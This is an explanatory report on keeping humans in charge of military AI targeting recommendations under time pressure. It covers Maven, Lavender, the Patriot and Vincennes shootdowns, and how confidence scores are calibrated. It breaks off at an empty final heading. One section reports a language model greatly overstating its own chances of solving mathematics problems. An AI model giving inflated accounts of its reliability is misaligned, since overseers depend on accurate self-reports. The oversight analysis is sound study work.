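# Human Oversight of Military AI Recommendations Under Time Pressure, and How Uncertainty Estimates Affect It

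## Military AI recommendations and the people who review them

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target, a classification or a course of action, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to help air defence crews detect objects in the sky. The older programs follow fixed rules and return the same answer to the same input, such as an aircraft's range computed from its fuel level and speed. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, contrast these with newer machine-learning systems, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The newer systems process more material than any staff could read, and each output has some chance of being wrong.

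Armed forces respond to that risk by keeping a person in charge of the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. According to DefenseScoop, he said during the 2026 war with Iran that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. He added that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days. It is hard to combine this pace with human control because the person who must check the recommendations still reads at human speed.

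That person is the reviewer, who may be an analyst, an operator or a commander. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role in a decision, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

### From sensor data to a strike

No armed force publishes its full targeting workflow, but the outline is public. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, works through a hypothetical case, and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the surrounding staff process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows what appears on the user's screen. Suppose the target is a missile launcher hidden under netting.

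1. A commander asks for targeting options. Intelligence staff use satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. People decide here what to look for and what to leave alone. An outdated entry can pass through every later step, as appears to have happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.
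2. A computer-vision model, which is software that recognises objects in images, scans satellite or drone pictures and draws a yellow box around the likely launcher. An analyst can confirm the label or strike it out.
3. The system combines the detection with other evidence, such as intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts from people nearby. It returns a ranked target list, and each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to civilians and their surroundings. A targeting analyst chooses from the list, and can open the sources or pass over an entry.
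4. The analyst asks for strike options. The system pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A "weaponeer", the specialist who matches weapons to targets, can change the pairing. If the launcher is about to move, the analyst can ask for new options that use only forces already in the area. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case the one munition left has a larger blast radius, so the system revises its damage estimate.
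5. A military lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike and can object to it.
6. The commander weighs the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians, then approves, refuses or sends the plan back.
7. Operations staff issue orders to the units and watch the result on video. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the US system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. An analyst who lets a mistaken damage report through at this point starts the next round with an error in it.

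The commander gives formal approval at step six, but by then sees only what the first five steps have kept. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software structures the decision before the human is involved. If the model misses a launcher at step two, nobody gets the chance to object later. The analysts at steps two and three are therefore as much reviewers as the commander is, and they are often the last people to look at the raw image.

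The software also removes the gaps between steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the job had once taken eight or nine systems, with humans "literally moving detections left and right", and that one system now does it all. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University of how one army corps replaced the manual process, describes that process as riddled with inefficiencies and openings for error. Still, each handover meant that another person looked at the target. A single-screen workflow keeps that benefit only if someone deliberately restores those checks.

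### In, on and out of the loop

A decision-support system only makes recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The same image-recognition model can be used in either. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses an American attempt to move such models from satellite imagery onto drones, with disappointing results. The two kinds of system differ more in their legal treatment than in their technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, covers the weapons but not the recommendation software.

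Three phrases describe a person's role in a system's actions. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, no person takes part at the moment of action. The first two differ in practice when the person does nothing, whether because of overload, doubt or a dropped connection. A strike then goes ahead if the human is on the loop, but not if the human is in the loop.

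Decision-support systems keep a human reviewer in the loop, at least formally. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior US defence official said that having a platform generate targets for humans to review is fundamentally different from doing the targeting from the platform itself.

The phrases also describe who has the power to act, but not how well that person uses it. A commander who approves forty strikes after glancing at each is in the loop for all forty. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval "could end up just being a mere formality".

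### Four outcomes of a review

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or rejects it.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer follows it** | Correct action | The error goes through (automation bias) |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Sound advice goes to waste (algorithm aversion) | The review catches the error |

Review changes the outcome only in the bottom row. A reviewer who follows every recommendation just delays the decision and signs off on it. One who readily rejects recommendations will catch errors but also discard good advice. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

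Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The table has no cell for errors of omission because the system makes no recommendation in those cases. An approval step cannot catch these errors, so someone has to look for problems independently of the system.

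Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

Anyone who counts these outcomes must first decide whether "right" refers to the identification of an object or the recommendation to strike it. A commander may accept that the object is a launcher but refuse to strike it because a clinic stands next door. The commander has rejected a wrong recommendation based on a correct identification, so the refusal is not a sign of aversion.

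A confidence score is a number a system attaches to an output to express how likely that output is to be right. If the scores are accurate, a reviewer with only a minute can use it to check an output marked 60% before one marked 99%.

### The systems in use

The best documented system is American. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was filming far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data-analytics company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, the software platform that commanders and analysts now use.

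Maven shows drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one shared map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, which CSIS cites. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit them. A user can then order the strike and watch its effect in the same program.

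Since late 2024 Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, the type of AI that powers chatbots. Accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by category and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Manson, whose book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews, says that language models speed up the process while computer vision finds the targets. Her account and Defense One's fit the history better, because Maven was detecting objects years before it had a language model. A language model could still be sorting the list that a reviewer then reads from the top.

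Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the whole US Marine Corps has had access since 1 October; until then, only selected commands held licences. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Claude's place in Maven has been less settled. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, Claude's developer, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over terms of use, and a federal judge permanently blocked that label in August, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026).

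Kahn and colleagues write that Israel has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to press accounts from 2023 and 2024, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates individual people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The minimum rating commanders required before acting is disputed. An analyst reviewing a Gospel recommendation can look at a picture of the building, but membership of an armed group is inferred from data such as a person's contacts, and no single image will confirm it.

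Ukraine's Delta is closer to Maven's shared map. It combines battlefield sensor data so that units can search it. With related Ukrainian systems, it also provides algorithmic recommendations based on the data.

### How fast the recommendations come

The most often quoted figure is that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command released the number, and NTD's *US Strikes More Than 1,000 Targets in Iran on First Day* (2026) gives it as the combined total for American and Israeli forces. CSIS attributes the strikes to the United States alone, with Maven's help. It calls the pace a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't give the earlier number.

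A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't measure how long anyone had to review each target. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes resulted from "months and in some cases years" of planning against that set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Staff could have checked many of those targets long before the war. Hurried reviews more likely came later, once forces began hunting targets that moved or had not been listed in advance. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that officials credit Maven with helping to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

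Probasco reported in August 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The Iraq cell is widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. But the corps achieved this in exercises, against practice targets. Probasco drew on interviews with people who built and used the system and on a visit to one exercise, and does not say how the corps measured performance. The comparison supports a claim about output per person but does not show how many wrong targets each cell would have let through.

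Army leaders wanted to go further. Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" on the battlefield in one hour, counting targets dismissed as well as targets chosen, or one decision every 3.6 seconds. If all 20 members of such a cell only reviewed targets, and no target needed a second opinion, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

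## Deciding whether a person must approve

Whether a person should have to approve a recommendation depends on what they can find out in the time available and what happens while they decide. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls for a person in the loop who has the time and information to refuse. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct control of each action defeats the purpose of fast systems, and that commanders should instead exercise control through orders given beforehand. Both papers would keep people responsible for the use of force, but they disagree about when a person should decide.

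### What a person can add

Amoroso and colleagues call the human reviewer a fail-safe who catches failures that the system cannot. Testing can show that a system is right 99 times in 100, but not which case it will get wrong. Researchers who deliberately feed such systems misleading images have also found mistakes that a person looking at the same image would not make. Because people and software fail in different ways, a reviewer can catch errors that the software missed.

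Requiring human approval only works if the reviewer looks at something other than the system's output. An analyst who sees the label "launcher" and a score, but not the image, has no grounds to disagree. A person also adds little to a measurement that sensors make better than eyes do, such as the speed of an incoming missile.

The case for human review is stronger when software is used on a large scale. A soldier who mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck makes one mistake, but software with that fault will repeat it wherever a similar vehicle appears. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, raised this problem when it examined the Patriot air defence system's record in the 2003 Iraq war. About 60 Patriot batteries were operating among 41,000 coalition flights, which created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare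 fault could cause deaths.

An alert reviewer might stop such a series after the first case. But reviewers share training, rules and screens, so their mistakes repeat too. A reviewer who sees one recommendation in fifty may never notice the pattern, so someone has to collect the rejections and compare them.

People can also weigh things that no targeting database holds. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still anger a government whose support a peace settlement needs, divide a coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying the force with intelligence.

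Summers sees no fixed rule that could settle such questions, which also take much longer than a minute to think through. Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their current model of oversight when decisions are made at machine speed. They should redesign it, in Summers's view, and allied governments should agree now on which judgements people must keep making.

### What waiting costs

Some attacks leave a defender very little time. During the 2003 war, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, as it would need to be against heavy missile attacks. Yet the board recommended more operator control. There had been only one enemy missile for about every 4,000 friendly flights, so crews were using procedures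 designed for heavy attacks when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

Hesitating to fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) lists the memory of the Stark among the reasons another captain fired on an airliner the following year.

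Stressed people make mistakes too. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the optimists' view that software will reduce civilian deaths and other errors that soldiers make when they have little information or time. If the software errs less often than the reviewer, requiring the reviewer's approval can make the outcome worse.

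If 900 of 1,000 strike recommendations are right, a hurried reviewer who catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects one in 20 of the right ones prevents 50 wrongful strikes and blocks 45 sound ones. If 990 are right, the same reviewer prevents five wrongful strikes and blocks about 50 sound ones. Review is then worthwhile only if one wrongful strike does more harm than losing ten targets. A commander might readily accept losing ten targets to avoid wrongly bombing a block of flats, but not when those targets are missiles about to hit barracks.

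The case for dropping human approval depends on a reliable estimate of the system's error rate. A commander who believes a system is right 99% of the time will see little point in reviewing its recommendations, and may not know that its accuracy has fallen to 90% in new terrain or weather.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civil and military aircraft used. The cruiser's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their course, speed and height. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry after the cruiser shot down the airliner, could compare the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes. Times are in GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

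| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, sending a transponder code of a type open to any aircraft | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells the captain that it may be a commercial flight; the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
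| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, who has permission to fire at this range, holds off while the ship repeats its warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Another operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor. They killed all of the roughly 290 people on board.

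Both false reports came from the crew. The identification supervisor had selected the aircraft as it left the runway but then failed to move the range setting on the transponder reader to follow it, so the reader may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator who reported that the aircraft was descending had a screen that showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is already sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief.

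The senior air defence officer passed the report to the captain without checking the nearest console. The officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large display in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while also dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain actually had less than a minute to decide.

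Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was closing on a ship in combat and did not answer warnings.

The inquiry's findings do not support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation of the case as algorithm aversion. Aegis gave the crew an accurate height, course and transponder code, but made no recommendation for them to reject. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that identification remained a matter for human judgement. The crew relied on what colleagues said aloud and did not check it against the screens.

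A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 miles to the east. At least one of its operators thought the track was a flight of pilgrims to Mecca. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat to the Sides and turned to another track. The calmer crew of the Sides had similar data and did not interpret the track as an attack, though the comparison is loose because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes and the Sides was not in the gunfight.

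### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

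The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, sets out how little the battery had to go on:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning.
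- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification check that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture.

The board found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

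About a week and a half later, Patriot made the same kind of mistake with an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* says the people on watch in both cases deferred to the machine's analysis.

Army officials disagreed about where the fault lay. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Major General Michael Vane, then the chief of air defence artillery, was concerned about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that pointed to training instead. For 12 years the Army had taught Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot,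 took a similar view. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes him calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

A commander might tell crews to trust the machine if he knew only about the Vincennes, or not to trust it if he knew only about Patriot. Neither instruction helps a crew that cannot tell which situation it is in. Both crews needed information that did not depend on what they already believed. For the Vincennes crew, that was the altitude on a nearby console. For the Patriot crew, it would have been word from headquarters that friendly aircraft were returning, which was hard to get because of the missing equipment.

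The Tornado case also shows that a deadline can depend on the classification the crew is supposed to check. A real anti-radiation missile would have left the crew about a minute, so they hurried, but there was no deadline because the aircraft was a Tornado on its way home. If the screen had shown that the classification was doubtful, they would have had reason to doubt the deadline too.

### Who answers for the decision

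Amoroso and colleagues give the human approver a second role, as the person who must answer for a strike. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, explains how this can go wrong. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system can similarly take the blame, despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A reviewer with a few seconds and no access to the evidence would be in that position.

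Before a strike, though, a reviewer can have an incentive to accept the system's recommendation. Amoroso and colleagues note that a reviewer who wrongly overrides the system is personally blamed, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people who share a decision with a machine feel less guilt and may take less care. So a reviewer may feel too little responsibility before a strike and get too much blame afterwards. More time and better information would help with both problems.

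The official inquiries into the two shootdowns blamed no individual. Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US naval personnel. Crist had reported an administrative censure, but a covering memorandum that the Department of Defense published with the inquiry directed that the censure "should be withdrawn". The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and listed faults in criteria, training, communications and planning. A person decided to fire in both cases, but the victims' families still had no one to hold responsible.

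Hepworth and colleagues argue that accountability does not require an approver at the last step, because a chain of people always makes the decisions that lead to a system's deployment. But a long chain can leave each person with only a small share of the responsibility, so Amoroso and colleagues want armed forces to spell out who is responsible for what when they design, deploy and operate a system.

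### Where the shortage of time comes from

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time pressure. Time is inherently scarce when something outside the organisation, such as a missile's flight time, sets the limit. Scarcity is induced when the organisation sets the pace, for instance when commanders expect staff to keep up with the software.

Time is inherently scarce in nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and in that time leaders must establish whether the attack is real and decide how to respond. The major nuclear powers seem to agree that humans must make this decision. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster processing of sensor data will give leaders more time to make it.

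Amoroso and colleagues doubt that it will. No accuracy figure can rule out a rare false alarm, and a false alarm here could start a nuclear war, so staff would have to verify every warning. They would need longer if they could not see how the system had reached its answer. If, for example, software saved three minutes on detection but staff needed five extra minutes to check its output, leaders would have two minutes less than before.

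Giving a person time to assess a missile warning has mattered in practice. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Another officer might have judged differently, but an automatic response would have given no one the chance to assess the warning.

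Amoroso and colleagues use Gaza as their example of induced scarcity, citing reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call. Anonymous Israeli sources told the magazines that automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, just to make sure the target was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

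Whoever is right, a system that produces 100 targets a day leaves time for checks longer than 20 seconds. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift could give each target nearly five minutes, and ten reviewers could give each one 48 minutes. A commander can relieve induced scarcity by adding reviewers, dropping the quota or striking fewer targets, but none of these measures would give a crew more time to respond to an incoming ballistic missile.

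In many wartime decisions, the time pressure comes partly from the situation and partly from the military's own choices. A launcher may drive off within minutes, but a headquarters that chose to cut its staff to 20 also limited how many launchers it can examine at once. Competition makes the two sources of pressure harder to separate. Amoroso and colleagues warn that fear of a faster enemy is already shaping the doctrine of leading military powers.

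### Setting the rules beforehand

If there is no time to decide at the moment of action, a commander can decide earlier. Hepworth and colleagues, who write mainly about robotic systems, call this "meaningful human command". They base it on mission command, in which commanders set out the purpose, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, and trust subordinates to work out the details. A machine would act within such bounds without needing approval each time. For example, a commander might permit an air defence battery to fire at anything above a certain speed inside a certain area.

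The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant a more literal kind of advance instruction. It was modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would accept, in case they later become unable to say.

Hepworth and colleagues give two practical reasons for the change. Direct human control relies on a communication link that an enemy can jam, and it removes the speed advantage that made the system worth buying.

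One objection is that good subordinates understand what the commander wants and notice when an order no longer fits the situation. In their own paper, Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust as a principle of mission command that does not apply to machines, and they rate shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. They also accept that uncertainty on the battlefield limits how well a machine can act on a commander's intent.

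Advance rules can also be wrong, as they were in both shootdowns. Local directives in the Gulf required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction afterwards. In Kuwait, the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the British board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A bad rule misclassifies everything that fits it, and a crew trained to trust the system is unlikely to object.

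A crew may have a minute to check a track, but staff can spend weeks checking a rule. Staff could run the rule against thousands of recorded friendly flights and count how many the system would have shot down. That test would probably have shown that the criteria were loose enough to match a descending Tornado.

Rules set in advance work best when a few measurable conditions are enough to make the decision. Summers points out that automated air defences already complete engagements without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions and using parameters that a person has set. Speed, height and location may be enough to identify an incoming missile, but no such list is enough to decide whether to bomb a house in a crowded city.

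A commander can combine the two approaches. For example, a rule might permit automatic fire at fast objects that approach over open sea and meet a minimum confidence score, and require approval for everything else. The minimum is useful only if the score is accurate.

The table applies these arguments to four cases. The times are typical, and the last column gives the arrangement that the evidence above supports.

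| Case | Time available | Reversibility | What a person could add | Where human control fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Seconds to about a minute | None: a wrong shot can kill a friendly crew, and a missed missile can kill the defenders | A check for friendly aircraft, if the link to the wider air picture works | Rules set beforehand, with a person on the loop |
| Moving target | Minutes | The strike is final, but a target that escapes may reappear | A fresh look at the image and at who is nearby | Approval, with no strike if the reviewer does not answer |
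| Planned strike on a building | Hours to months | The strike is final, but a delay usually costs little | A current check on who uses the building, and a judgement on whether the strike is wise | Approval by someone who can see the underlying evidence |
| Nuclear warning | Less than 30 minutes | A launch is final; waiting may cost the chance to respond before impact | Confirmation from separate sensors, and a judgement on whether an attack makes sense | Approval in every case |

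## Getting the system to state how likely it is to be wrong

An image-recognition model produces a confidence score for every picture, even one unlike anything in its training data. Anyone relying on the score needs to know what it refers to, how well it has matched actual results, and whether it still does where the system now operates.

### Where the number comes from

An image-recognition model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Engineers give it pictures with known labels, such as "launcher" or "bus", and a training program adjusts the values until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new picture, the function computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If "launcher" gets 0.92, the screen shows 92%. Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence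 AI*, describes the result as the probability of each label given the picture, as far as the training data can show. At this stage, nobody has checked how often answers with a score of 92% are right.

Stadelmann uses a curve fitted through 11 points to illustrate what can go wrong. Where the points are close together but contain small measurement errors, the curve is slightly off. Where the points are far apart, the curve can be far from the truth, yet it still gives an exact value at every position.

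Small measurement errors create uncertainty from noisy data, which statisticians call aleatoric. In a targeting system, it comes from haze, a blurred frame or netting over half the vehicle. More training images will not remove it, though a second sensor might. The gap in the curve creates uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic. A model trained only on images of launchers in the desert has little basis for identifying one in snow, even in a sharp image. The model's confidence score tends to fall when an image is blurred, but it may not fall when the image is unlike the training data.

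A confidence score also applies only to one particular claim. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor said that all three were farm labourers on their way home, which the US military disputed. A score of 99% for "vehicle" would have been accurate in either case, but it would have given the commander no information about the people inside.

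### Checking the number

Testers check the system's confidence scores on pictures it was not trained on. They group its outputs by score and count how many in each group are right. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs marked 90% will be right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sums this up in one figure. The tester takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that the result depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups.

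A system can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for deciding which outputs to check. Suppose one object in ten in some area is military, and the system marks every object "10% likely to be military". The estimate is right on average, but a reviewer with time to open only five images can't tell which five to choose. Ranking ability must be measured separately, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes scores that help someone decide when to distrust an answer from scores that can be treated as true probabilities.

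The Brier score covers both qualities. For each output, the tester subtracts the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. An output marked 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A system gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probability, so exaggeration does not pay. The score splits into three parts:

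Brier score = C − R + U

- C is the calibration part: the squared gap between average score and share right in each group, averaged over the groups by size.
- R is the ranking part: the squared gap between each group's share right and the overall share right, averaged in the same way. It is larger when high-scoring outputs really are right more often, and it lowers the total.
- U is the overall share right multiplied by the overall share wrong. It depends on how hard the task is for the system, and the confidence scores do not affect it.

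The split is exact when all outputs in a group have the same score, and close otherwise. The clearest recent data to apply it to come from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give its probability of success on each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's estimates for these averaged 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%).

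| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

For these groups, C is 0.267, R is 0.010 and U is 0.093, which gives a Brier score of 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues' exact Brier score is 0.351, and their ECE is 0.513. Nearly all of the avoidable error comes from calibration. Ignoring the model and assigning 10.3% to every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.093.

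The scores were still somewhat useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could use the scores to choose where to start, but would be badly misled by treating any of them as the actual chance of success.

Khaitan and colleagues had only nine successes, so they put the plausible range for the true success rate at 5.5% to 18.5%, and their top group contains a single problem. Small samples also make it hard for military testers to check the scores that matter most. Suppose they check 100 outputs marked 99%, and the system is really right 97% of the time at that score. About one time in five, the batch will contain no more than one error, and the 99% score will appear accurate.

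### Repairing the number without improving the ranking

If outputs marked 95% are right only 81% of the time, testers can rescale the scores. They fit the adjustment on one set of held-out pictures and should check it on another. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to match the held-out results. When the constant is 2, this is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which become about 10 to 1, or 91%. A score of 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%.

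Rescaling changes a yes-or-no detector's confidence numbers but keeps them in the same order. The calibration part of the Brier score shrinks, and AUROC stays the same. A reviewer who starts with the least certain output will still open the images in the same order. Rescaling matters when a rule compares the number with a fixed action threshold, or when a commander weighs it against possible harm to civilians. Improving the ranking requires new information, such as from another sensor or a better model.

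The repair also works only on average. A system that is overconfident about trucks and underconfident about tanks can pass the test because the two errors cancel out. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that acting on a calibrated model's probabilities gives the best results averaged over many cases, but this does not guarantee the best result in any single case.

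The held-out labels also have to be right. If a labeller has marked a bus as a launcher and the system makes the same mistake, the calibration test scores its answer as correct. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's early team used volunteers from the armed services to label images. Their work was inconsistent, and some of them got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

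### The same detector in a different place

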